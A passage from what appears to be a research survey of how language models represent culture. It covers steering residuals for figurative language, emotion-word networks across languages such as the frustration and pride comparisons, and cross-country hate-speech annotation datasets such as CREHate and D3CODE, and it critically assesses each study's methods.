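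Some residuals have strong effects that don't show in the averages. For metaphor in Qwen3-8B, the residual lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points in English and 8.8 in Spanish, but raised it by 30.4 in Chinese and 48.0 in Italian. Culture is a doubtful explanation, because Italian and Spanish are closely related and gave opposite results. The source of the examples may matter more, since the English and Spanish metaphors came from the same collection, while the Italian and Chinese ones each came from a different one. The residuals may therefore partly represent the collections.

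The shared part is also only partly figurative. As a control, Liu and colleagues averaged vectors for the wrong figures of speech, for example using idiom, irony and sarcasm to produce metaphor. In English and Chinese, this raised the average rate from 16.1% to 22.8%, compared with 25.3% for the right figure. So most of the gain came from something common to all four figures, possibly the difference between lively prose and the plain image captions used for contrast.

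A small experiment with better-matched texts suggests that genre is not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues built metaphor vectors from 50 pairs of sentences per language, each pair expressing roughly the same meaning with and without a metaphor. The Chinese vector raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%, and the English vector raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%.

### Why weak steering is weak evidence

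It would be natural to conclude that the residuals contain little of interest, cultural or otherwise. Steering is a poor test of this, because a direction can carry information about a concept without being a good way to change the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They started from the difference of means, Δμ, and varied how far it took account of the spread of texts with the same label:

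w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the covariance of the activations among texts with the same label. A small λ reduces the weight of directions along which these texts vary a lot, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. With the disturbance to unrelated text held constant, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best vector for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best vector for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A residual that steers badly may therefore still help a probe.

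Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why steering can fail. They show that a small push along a direction v changes the probability of words expressing a concept by approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a change in activations into changes in the scores of possible next words, and r marks the words that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor is small if later layers hardly react to v. The second is small if the context makes words for the concept unlikely, and the third is small or negative if v promotes the wrong words. In tests on 50 concepts in four older models, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low second factor by 95%.

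The second factor matters especially for cultural norms. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already among the most likely 2.5%. If a Chinese residual contained a norm about addressing superiors, few prompts in the figurative-language study would give the model a reason to apply it, because they were captions of everyday scenes, such as a kitchen or a boy hitting a baseball.

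A model can also represent a concept in a form that adding a vector does not affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, a nonlinear probe could read factual concepts although steering there had no effect. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), adding directions for whole languages systematically shifted next-word scores but gave only limited control over the text. Steering too strongly can also hide an effect. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B in seven languages with vectors 10 to 16 times as strong as in their main experiments. At the two higher strengths, the only outputs that expressed their concept were for "uses first-person", where the model repeated "I".

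Rescaling the residuals creates a further problem. If a language's vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean of the others, its residual has only about 31% of the original length. Restoring the residual to full length magnifies everything in it about threefold, including sampling noise, which could obscure a weak cultural signal.

Liu and colleagues counted how often a figure of speech appeared. That count would stay the same if a residual led a model to replace an imported metaphor with one that Chinese readers find natural. To detect such a change, Chinese readers would have to compare outputs with and without the residual and judge which metaphors suit the situation.

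## Emotion words across languages

Psychologists and linguists have measured how the meanings of emotion words vary between languages, and researchers can compare a model's emotion directions with these measurements. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) is the largest such study and covers 2,474 languages.

### One word for several concepts

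Jackson and colleagues relied on colexification, the use of one word for several related concepts. French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", and Mandarin *jiāo'ào* means both "proud" and "arrogant". For each language family, the researchers built a network of 24 emotion concepts, such as anger, grief and hope. The more languages use one word for two concepts, the stronger the link between them. The researchers then looked for communities, groups of concepts with stronger links to each other than to the rest.

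If many languages use one word for two emotions, people probably find those emotions similar. A shared word in a single language is weak evidence of similarity, since French uses "femme" for both "woman" and "wife" and French speakers know the difference.

All the language families distinguished emotions mainly by valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and physiological activation, usually called arousal, which is how intense or agitated it is. Excitement and contentment, for example, have similar valence but different arousal. The networks otherwise varied significantly, and geographic proximity between families predicted the variation. Neighbors exchange both words and customs, so the pattern does not show that culture alone is responsible.

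A model that had learned these meanings would therefore represent emotions similarly in all languages at a coarse level. Finding that joy and anger are far apart in both Hindi and English gives little evidence about whether pride or frustration has the same meaning in both.

### The case for a universal emotion space

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, argue that language models have a universal emotional subspace, a small set of directions that represents emotion across languages. They first used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which activations varied most on a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences and several emotional versions of them. They then used eight datasets written by people in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, with texts ranging from Reddit comments to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

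For each emotion, they averaged the activations of all texts with that label and computed the cosine between this average and the synthetic centroid. They tested five versions of three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. The average cosine ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for the English datasets and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the others. The first direction of the subspace looked like valence, with happiness and excitement toward one end and anger and fear toward the other.

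These averages include only comparisons between matching emotions, such as anger in one dataset with anger in another. Mean activations often share a large component unrelated to the label, so a cosine of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar anger in one dataset is to joy in another.

The choice of labels also favors agreement. Each dataset sorts texts into named categories, and the comparison includes only categories with a counterpart in the synthetic collection. A feeling that fits none of these categories is either given the nearest label or left out.

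Reichman and colleagues also fitted a linear map W from the activations for human-written texts, Y, to those for synthetic texts with the same emotion labels, X:

W* = argmin ‖YW − X‖²

Unlike the rotation in Procrustes analysis, the linear map W can stretch and compress the space. It is also fitted using the emotion labels, which a rotation fitted on neutral sentences does not use. If anger were closer to sadness in Hindi than in English, W could remove part of that difference. A small remaining error therefore shows that a linear map can align the emotion categories, but their relations to each other may have differed before the mapping.

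A stricter check is whether distances between texts stay the same. The Stress-2 measure divides the squared changes in distance by the squared distances. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, it was 0.22 for both English and non-English emotional texts and 0.28 for arithmetic word problems, which served as a control, so it barely distinguishes the two kinds of text. The average factor by which distances stretched differs more, at 29 for arithmetic and about 0.8 to 1.0 for emotional texts. But the average for emotional texts leaves out four of the nine sets (counting one dataset's English and Spanish parts separately), all of which were highly distorted in many layers. English Reddit comments and German plays were both highly distorted in 71% of layers, so the kind of text may matter more than the language.

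Linear probes on the synthetic subspace identified the emotion in human-written texts with an average accuracy of 0.39 to 0.47. Guessing among the study's nine emotions would give about 0.11, so the subspace contains information about emotion, but the probes still misclassified most texts. In four of the five models, accuracy was 0.11 for both languages in EmoEvent, a collection of English and Spanish tweets, and 0.40 to 0.66 on everything else. The low EmoEvent accuracy probably comes from the dataset or its labels, because it is the same in both languages.

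The results support a shared set of broad emotion categories. Reichman and colleagues limit their claim to the directions of emotions, not their exact distances. The low accuracy is not evidence of cultural differences, because the probes in the same four models did about as poorly on English Reddit comments (0.40 to 0.49) as on German plays (0.43 to 0.45).

Valence also appears when researchers start from native speakers' associations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, took the words that English and Chinese speakers associate with each of 26 emotions and built a separate emotion space for each language in two models from 2024. They then compressed each space to three dimensions, using the emotion labels to help separate the emotions. All three dimensions correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal.

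Arousal is less stable than valence. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, built vectors for 171 emotions in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, from stories the models had written. The main direction of variation among the vectors correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The second direction's correlation with arousal ratings reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model read them. A difference between two languages in how emotion vectors encode arousal may therefore come from the stories used to build the vectors.

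### Networks of emotion words

Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, looked for finer differences by building a model's counterpart to the colexification networks. The three models they used, all from 2025, were Qwen3-8B, Ministral 3 8B from the French company Mistral, and Gemma-3-12B. Their texts are personal stories in English, Spanish, French or Mandarin, from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, in which the writers name their own feelings in the form "I feel X".

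For each language, Ries and colleagues took the 200 most common terms and up to 20 passages containing each. They rescaled the activations for the term itself so that a few dimensions with very large values would not dominate, then averaged them over its passages. They measured the strength of the link between two terms as the cosine between their averages.

To compare these networks with the human ones, they assigned the terms to the 24 concepts of Jackson and colleagues. "Angry", "annoyed" and "furious", for example, all count as anger. For language l and language family F, the fit between the two networks is

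A(l,F) = mean cosine within F's communities − mean cosine between them

A high value means that terms grouped together in the family's colexification network are also close together in the model. Ries and colleagues then compared A(l, Indo-European) with A(l, Sino-Tibetan). In all three models, English, French and Spanish matched the Indo-European network more closely, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than Mandarin did. Randomly reassigning the concepts to communities gave p = 0.011 for Qwen3 and Gemma-3 and p = 0.031 for Ministral 3.

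This result is harder to attribute to encoding differences than a low cosine between two directions would be. The comparison uses only relations within each language, so shifting or rotating all of a language's terms together doesn't change the cosines after centering. The comparison also has an independent human reference.

Some linguistic explanations remain possible, though. Mandarin is the only Sino-Tibetan language in the sample, so anything peculiar to it could contribute, as with the Mandarin offset. Chinese emotion words often share characters. In one of the communities in Qwen3, the words for "sorrowful" (*bēishāng*), "heartbroken" (*shāngxīn*) and "wistful" (*shānggǎn*) all contain the character for "wound", which could bring their activations closer together. French and Spanish have a different complication, because masculine and feminine forms such as *déçu* and *déçue* ("disappointed")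 count as separate terms among the 200.

### Frustration and pride

The most detailed human evidence concerns frustration. *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages* (Soriano and Ogarkova, 2025) compares the English word with its Spanish, French and German cognates, which dictionaries give as its translations. In one of its studies, 254 native speakers across the four languages rated anger words on 95 features, such as whether someone feeling the emotion speaks loudly, lowers their head or wants to withdraw.

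English "frustration" grouped with typical anger words. The other three formed a separate cluster with English "resentment". People with *frustración* are more likely to feel weak, slump and be alone, while English "frustration" goes with loud speech, a raised chin and someone else being to blame. Soriano and Ogarkova call this a contrast between high-power and low-power anger.

Ries and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their networks by listing the five terms closest to "frustrated" in each language. The table shows the human ratings next to the closest terms in Qwen3-8B, translated into English. The correlations measure how similar the ratings for "frustration" are to the ratings for typical anger words.

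| Language | Correlation with typical anger words in human ratings | Nearest terms in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | *angry* 0.75, *annoyed* 0.83 | annoyed, irritated, upset, angry, furious |
| French | *colère* 0.59 | offended, irritated, disappointed, helpless, furious |
| Spanish | *ira* 0.27, *rabia* 0.42 | discouraged, desperate, distressed, annoyed, disappointed |

In English, "angry" is among the five nearest terms to "frustrated" in all three models. In Spanish, the nearest term is "discouraged" in Qwen3 and "distressed" in the other two. Ries and colleagues group French with Spanish, but the French neighbors are mixed and include "irritated" and "furious" in every model. French also falls between English and Spanish in the human correlations. The models may have learned a gradation across the languages as well as the contrast between English and the other two, but three languages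 are too few to establish a gradation.

This is a difference in content, because the concept has a different relation to anger, but it does not show that English and Spanish speakers feel differently when things go wrong. Soriano and Ogarkova also gave a small group of speakers five scenarios, such as a computer crash just before a deadline, and asked what they would feel. English speakers mentioned frustration about as often as anger, while speakers of the other languages used their main anger word far more often. The groups may have had much the same feeling and used different words for it. In that case, *frustrado* is a poor translation of "frustrated", and a comparison with a different Spanish word might show no gap.

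The evidence for pride is weaker. Research by van Osch and colleagues indicates that Western speakers generally interpret pride more positively than Asian speakers do. Ries and colleagues report that the nearest terms to Mandarin *zìháo* ("proud") include negative ones in every model. In Qwen3, however, the only one of the five nearest terms that could count as negative is *jiāo'ào*, which can mean "proud" as well as "arrogant". The other four are "gratified", "honored", "glad" and "satisfied". In Ministral 3, "ashamed" is among the five nearest terms in both Mandarin and English. Only Gemma-3 shows a clear contrast, with "ashamed" and "guilty" near the Mandarin word and only positive terms near the English one.

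Even there, being close to "ashamed" need not mean that pride is unpleasant. Both emotions involve judging oneself, and words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences. Directly comparing the valence of the two words for pride would be a better test.

### Removing the effect of language

Ries and colleagues also put all 800 terms into one network. At first the terms grouped largely by language. In the middle third of the layers, only 13 to 27% of translation pairs were in the same community, compared with the 5 to 10% expected by chance.

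They then used regression to estimate how much of each cosine depends on the languages of the two terms, and subtracted that part. Suppose two Spanish terms have an average cosine of 0.3, while a Spanish and a Mandarin term average 0.1. A Spanish–Mandarin pair at 0.25 is then unusually close, even though its cosine is below the average for Spanish pairs. After this correction, 61 to 81% of translation pairs were in the same community, compared with 16 to 21% by chance.

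The languages separate in the combined network mostly because terms in the same language tend to resemble each other, whatever emotion they name. This tendency probably reflects encoding. Ries and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models encode language-specific relations between emotions, but translations that group together are better evidence of shared structure.

However, the shared structure is coarse. Five or six communities of equal size would give the chance level of 16 to 21%, and in Qwen3 one community contains "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" along with their French and Spanish equivalents. *Frustrado* can therefore count as a match for "frustrated" even if one is nearer to sadness and the other to anger. The correction does not rule out the difference in frustration, because that difference is too fine for this measure to detect.

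The remaining 19 to 39% of pairs may not all be cultural exceptions. Two terms count as a translation pair if the model translates them into the same English word, so the model's translation errors affect which terms are paired. Using English as the common standard also means that a French term and a Spanish term with different meanings to their speakers count as a pair if English has only one word for them.

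### Native ratings and English ratings

In a further experiment, Ries and colleagues tested whose sense of pleasantness the activations reflect. They trained probes to predict the valence and arousal of each emotion term from its activations in context, using the same activations with two sets of labels. One set came from a lexicon for the term's language, and the other consisted of English ratings of the model's English translations.

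They measured how easily a probe recovers the labels with minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender starts with a few labels, trains a probe on them, and uses its predictions to shorten the message for the next batch. If the activations predict the labels well after only a few examples, the message is short. Ries and colleagues express the benefit of English labels as

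recovered share = (C(xx→en) − C(xx)) / (C(en) − C(xx))

C(xx) is the compression with the language's own labels, C(xx→en) is the compression with English-derived labels, and C(en) is the compression for English texts with English labels. A value of zero means the English labels make no difference, 100% means they make valence as easy to recover as it is in English, and a negative value means they make valence harder to recover.

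Valence was easier to recover than arousal in every model. English-derived valence labels were easier to recover than the original labels for French and Spanish, but generally not for Mandarin. In Mandarin, the two sets of labels were about equally easy to recover in Ministral 3, but the English-derived labels were harder to recover in the early and middle layers of Gemma-3 and mostly harder in Qwen3.

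Ries and colleagues conclude that the models represent English-centered valence more prominently than native speakers' judgments of French and Spanish words. If so, the activations for a Spanish emotion term encode how pleasant an English speaker would find its translation, and a probe could work very well in Spanish while measuring pleasantness by English speakers' standards.

The French result does little to support this, because its lexicon is not really native. It comes from a project that generated word lists for 91 languages. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) criticized that project in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* for translating English lexicons and assuming that equivalent words have the same emotional value. The French comparison is therefore between two sets of English-based ratings. The French scores also have an unusually small spread, with a standard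 deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for English.

Spanish is a fairer test because its ratings come from native speakers, but the two sets of labels still differ in quality. The Spanish lexicon covers only 80% of the emotion terms, while the English one covers 98.5% of the English terms. An English-derived label can also average the ratings of several candidate translations, which smooths out errors. The model chose these translations, so they reflect how it already represents the word, which should make the labels easier to read from its activations.

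Averaging and self-translation would help in Mandarin too, but the English labels gave no such improvement there. Either Mandarin valence in these models is closer to Chinese raters' ratings, or translation from Mandarin loses more. English labels did worst in Qwen3, which was trained on a large amount of Chinese text. This fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second. A sharper test would use only terms that English and Spanish speakers rate differently, and check which group's ratings the activations match more closely.

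Differences between languages in how easily a probe recovers valence also do not in themselves indicate cultural differences. In Ministral 3, valence was harder to recover in Mandarin than in any other language, but in the other two models it was about as easy to recover in Mandarin as in French and Spanish. Ries and colleagues suggest that Ministral 3 has seen too little Mandarin, so its result would reflect a gap in the model's knowledge rather than how emotion works in Chinese culture.

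### What word use can explain

A language model learns emotion terms from the words around them. If English writers often use "frustrated" alongside "angry", and Spanish writers use *frustrado* alongside "discouraged", the model will place "frustrated" closer to anger and *frustrado* closer to discouragement. In one of their four studies, Soriano and Ogarkova analyzed which words occur together in sentences across large text collections, and found the same contrast as in people's ratings. The model's agreement with the human data is therefore unsurprising and probably comes from ordinary word use.

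How people use an emotion word can reflect how they understand the emotion, but it also depends on what they are writing about. With at most 20 passages per term, different topics across languages could change a term's neighbors, just as they could change a direction built from stories. A word's other senses can also affect its neighbors. *Frustrado* also describes a failed attempt, as in *un intento frustrado*, and this use may move it closer to disappointment.

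Word frequency is another possible influence. Soriano and Ogarkova found that "frustration" is more common in English than its cognates are in the other three languages, so models have had more chances to learn the English word. *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotion terms that models understand well from ones they understand poorly. A poorly understood term could have odd neighbors that provide no information about its speakers.

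Topic and frequency are unlikely to fully explain the contrast for frustration, because human speakers rated the word itself and their ratings showed the same contrast. Most of the other 200 terms have not been checked this way. Researchers could test them by giving models the same situations in each language and changing only the emotion word, which would hold the topic constant.

### What has changed since 2023

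Havaldar and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about the models of their time. They compared XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that turns text into vectors, with separate models for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each of 271 emotions, they measured the distance from a phrase such as "I feel joy" to every other emotion, then correlated these distances between languages.

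| Language compared with English | Separate models | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training had anchored the other languages to English. But the low figures for separate models are a doubtful baseline. With cosine distance, the Spanish figure fell to −0.22, which would imply that emotions close together in English tend to be far apart in Spanish. Differences between the models seem a more likely cause than differences between the speakers. The non-English phrases were also machine translations, and the 271 English emotions had only 210 distinct Chinese translations.

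XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed little sign of known cultural differences in pride and shame. In XLM-RoBERTa, English pride was slightly more positive than Japanese pride and English shame slightly more negative than Japanese shame, as expected, but English pride did not have the predicted higher arousal. GPT-3 did not consistently favor pride in English or shame in Japanese.

Ries and colleagues later used newer models, with text by native speakers and whole passages instead of translated phrases, and found the expected pattern for frustration. Havaldar and colleagues had used "I feel frustrated" and its standard Chinese translation, which is closer to "I feel dejected", as an example of a difference that alignment between languages destroys. The Spanish and French results show that current multilingual models can preserve this kind of difference. It is unclear how much of the progress is due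 to better models, because none of these studies applied the old method to the new models. The Spanish valence result suggests that some of the pull toward English remains.

### The same situation in six countries

Havaldar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would give culturally appropriate answers. They asked the models how they would feel in 19 situations, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors, and eight volunteers judged the answers. For China and Japan, the models did better when prompted in English with the country named than when prompted in Chinese or Japanese. In one Japanese answer, GPT-4 described confronting a friend at home as fun and exciting. The translation may partly explain this, since the Japanese prompt used *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest.

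In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 400 situations and collected local labels in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. They translated the questions before anyone labeled them and left out explicit emotion words, so differences in the meaning of a word like "frustrated" could not affect how people understood the questions. At least five native speakers in each country chose among joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Agreement between two countries' majority labels ranged from 29% of the situations (Germany and India) to 55% (Germany and the Emirates, and Ethiopia and the Emirates).

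Part of the disagreement may come from how people use the labels. Annotators in Germany and the Emirates often answered "neutral", and most in Germany did so even when asked how they would feel if their parents arranged their marriage without consulting them. Strong feelings about arranged marriage must be fairly common there, so some annotators may have chosen "neutral" when they were unsure or indifferent to the task.

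The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, often missed the differences. People in four of the six countries said they would feel guilty about not tipping a waiter, while those in Germany and the Emirates were neutral. GPT-4 predicted guilt for all six. The language of the prompt was a weak cue to the culture. Adding the country's name raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points for Hindi prompts, but by only one point for Spanish prompts.

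Each country in this study has its own language, so wording could still explain some of the disagreement between the study's annotators. Emotion words can also vary in meaning within a language. Soriano and Ogarkova cite studies that found that *orgoglio* ("pride") differs in meaning between northern and southern Italy, and *raiva* ("anger") between Portugal and Brazil. A single Italian direction for pride or Portuguese direction for anger would average over these differences.

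## Offensiveness judged in countries that share a language

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a dataset in which people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether the same English posts were hate speech. In the study by Belay and colleagues, by contrast, each of the six countries had a different language.

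When annotators in different countries rate the offensiveness of the same text, differences in their ratings cannot come from linguistic encoding. They may come from culture, but annotators may also know different slang, the samples may differ in age or ethnicity, and the instructions may affect the answers.

### Posts and annotators

CREHate contains 1,580 posts. Lee and colleagues took 980 from an older collection of mostly American social media posts. They gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, with 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find candidate posts, they used keywords that residents of each country supplied for groups people there often insult. Two local annotators gave each candidate a preliminary label. For each country, the researchers kept 50 posts that both annotators considered hateful, 50 that neither did, and 50 on which they disagreed.

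The roughly 1,060 annotators were nationals and residents of the country they represented and had spent most of their lives there. Five people from each country labeled each post as hate or non-hate, and the majority vote became the country's label. The instructions defined hate speech as an attack on a group or person for inherent characteristics such as race or religion. Insults to an individual for any other reason counted as non-hate, so the study covers only part of what people find offensive.

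### How often the countries agreed

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Most of this disagreement would occur without any difference between countries. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Agreement between the average pair of countries was only about two percentage points lower. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was more than eight standard deviations below the random groups' rate, so chance does not explain their disagreement.

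The random groups are an imperfect baseline because they mix countries. Two groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but five labels per country are too few to split into two groups. Australian and British annotators agreed more often than the random groups did, so two Australian groups might agree at least as often.

Singapore's annotators also disagreed with each other more than the other countries' annotators did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 in Singapore and 0.46 in the United States. *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) found that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American did. Some of Singapore's distance from the other countries may therefore come from noise in its majority votes.

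Lee and colleagues also report that countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less often (a correlation of −0.66 over ten pairs). But the four pairs that include Singapore have distances above 2, and the other six are below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other four countries. Of those four, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agreed with it least often.

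### Why people disagreed about a post

In one post from Singapore, the writer calls the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays sickening and complains of having encountered it many times. Australian and British annotators labeled the post as hate, while Singaporean annotators did not. The words are easy to understand in all three countries, so slang probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

Singaporeans may regard such a remark as ordinary grumbling between neighbors, which would be a difference in content. Australians and Britons, who know less about relations between Malays and other Singaporeans, may have just applied the definition they had read to a generalization about an ethnic group. The sample may also matter, because only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, while roughly one Singapore resident in seven is Malay and nearly all Malays there are Muslim. The majority label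 therefore probably leaves out the view of the people the post insults.

Another post joked that trees in Harlem are free public transit. Annotators in four countries labeled it as hate, but those in South Africa did not. The joke compares Black New Yorkers to monkeys, and a reader who doesn't know Harlem as a Black neighborhood would miss the insult. Missing knowledge seems a likelier explanation than greater tolerance of the insult, since 77% of the South African annotators were Black.

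Other figures also suggest that knowledge differed between countries. On the South African posts, Australians answered "I don't know" about 14% of the time and South Africans about 4%. Countries agreed on 80.5% of the older, mostly American posts but only 76.2% of the newer local ones. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately included local posts that divided people within their own country.

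Two of the researchers also examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries differed and judged the likely reason for each. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity, and the most common specific cause they identified was sarcasm. These are informed guesses, because they did not ask the annotators. Readers who disagree about whether a writer is being sarcastic may share a concept of hate speech and differ only about what the writer meant.

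### Samples and instructions

Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through one platform in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the other countries. The Americans were experienced workers with a special qualification, which may be why they agreed with each other more than annotators in the other countries did. 3% of the Americans were in their twenties, compared with 73% of the South Africans.

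Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed the labels with a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict annotators are and how hateful posts are. They grouped countries into cultural zones, based largely on answers to the World Values Survey. The zones did not significantly improve predictions on their own (p = 0.203), but they did once the model included age, gender and ethnicity (p = 0.008). Even then, the zones explained only about 1% of the variation between annotators. Ethnicity is hard to separate from country in this sample because every Singaporean annotator was Asian and 87% of the Americans were white.

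The instructions may have widened the differences between countries. Annotators were told to label posts from their cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would think, so some may have reported a national stereotype instead of a personal reaction.

### Twenty-one countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) collected personal judgments from a much larger group, 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight world regions. Each person rated 40 English comments, including five attention checks, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". In the resulting dataset, D3CODE, at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half were comments that earlier annotators had tended to disagree about, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

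Average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and its neighbors). Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in that half but still significant, so different readings of the word "offensive" explain only part of the differences.

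Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. These shares reflect how strict people are overall, so people in two countries with the same average rating could still object to different comments.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people agree more about what is offensive with others from their own region than with outsiders. In six of the eight regions, agreement was 15% to 36% higher among people from the same region. But agreement within regions was still low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance, probably partly because the comments were chosen to be contentious.

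Some comments do divide cultures sharply. Saakyan and colleagues cite one from D3CODE that calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with secular values considered it harmful, but all five from countries with more traditional values did. Both groups of countries place a similar emphasis on self-expression. The comment contains no slang, so different attitudes to religious institutions are a plausible explanation for the split.

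To estimate how common such comments are, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups along these two dimensions of values. In both D3CODE and CREHate, about 11% of the comments were probably considered unsafe by only one group. With a stricter threshold for certainty, the share across all their datasets fell to about 3%.

Unfamiliar language is harder to rule out in D3CODE than in a sample of native speakers, because many participants had learned English as a foreign language. Yet people in Oceania, North America and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Participants in those last two regions may have guessed when they were unsure, so "I don't understand" is a poor measure of comprehension.

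### The part played by moral values

Participants also answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination) statistically accounted for part of the regional differences. People who scored higher on either tended to find the comments more offensive, except in the Sinosphere.

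Davani and colleagues then split each person's care score into the average for their country and the person's deviation from it:

Care(i) = Care(c) + [Care(i) − Care(c)]

Here i is the person and c is the country. A one-point deviation was associated with an offensiveness rating 0.14 points higher, a clearly significant effect. The estimate for the country average was larger, at 0.27, but not significant (p = 0.087). Because 21 countries are too few to estimate the national effect precisely, Davani and colleagues' conclusion that individual values matter more than national ones is too strong for care.

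When Davani and colleagues grouped people by moral values instead of region, members of one group agreed with each other 46% more than with outsiders, a wider margin than in any region. Members of another group agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

### How well models match each country

Lee and colleagues tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are dated. Its answers matched country labels 78.2% of the time on average. They matched labels from the United States best and those from Singapore worst, with a gap of 6.0 percentage points on the full dataset and 6.8 on the older American posts. Naming the country in the question did not improve the match (middle column of the table). The last column gives results from Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026, *CALM*), who trained a system based on Qwen3-32B to take account of cultural cues.

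| Source of labels | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4, country named (%) | CALM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6 | 80.3 | 85.3 |
| Britain | 79.7 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| Australia | 78.0 | 78.0 | 83.2 |
| South Africa | 78.0 | 77.4 | 83.4 |
| Singapore | 74.7 | 73.3 | 81.4 |

GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels about as often as South African annotators did. The gap grew to 8.1 points on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, so noise in Singapore's labels was not its only cause. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) found a similar leaning toward American judgments in models of that period that could interpret memes.

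CALM's higher scores do not show that it adapts to each country. The five countries' labels overlap so much that a system that gave each post its majority label, regardless of country, would match the country labels 87.6% of the time on average. A better test would use only the posts on which the countries differ.

Cai and Zafarani tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the harder task of predicting individual annotators' labels in CREHate. It predicted 71.1% of the labels correctly without training on the task, while much smaller models trained on the dataset reached about 76%. The best system, which also used combinations of traits such as nationality, religion and gender, reached 77.4%. Removing the representation of the annotator's background lowered accuracy to 76.2%, so background helped only a little.

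Saakyan and colleagues asked two small recent models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge posts as raters from each of their four groups of countries would. On CREHate, both models did better than a system that labels every post unsafe, but they did not consistently beat it on D3CODE, which covers all four groups. None of these tests includes a flagship model from 2026, so the size of the gap in today's best models is unknown.

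### What a single English direction averages over

An offensiveness direction built from English texts depends on who labeled the texts. If a researcher pools labels from several countries, the direction is roughly a weighted average of the countries' directions, with more weight for countries that supply more labels. Taking a majority vote first can remove a country's view, because a post that only Singaporeans consider hateful is then labeled not hateful.

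The labels alone do not determine how far apart two countries' directions would be. Suppose that countries A and B label the same posts, and each considers half of them hateful. The difference between their difference-of-means directions is

v(A) − v(B) = 2d(m(A) − m(B))

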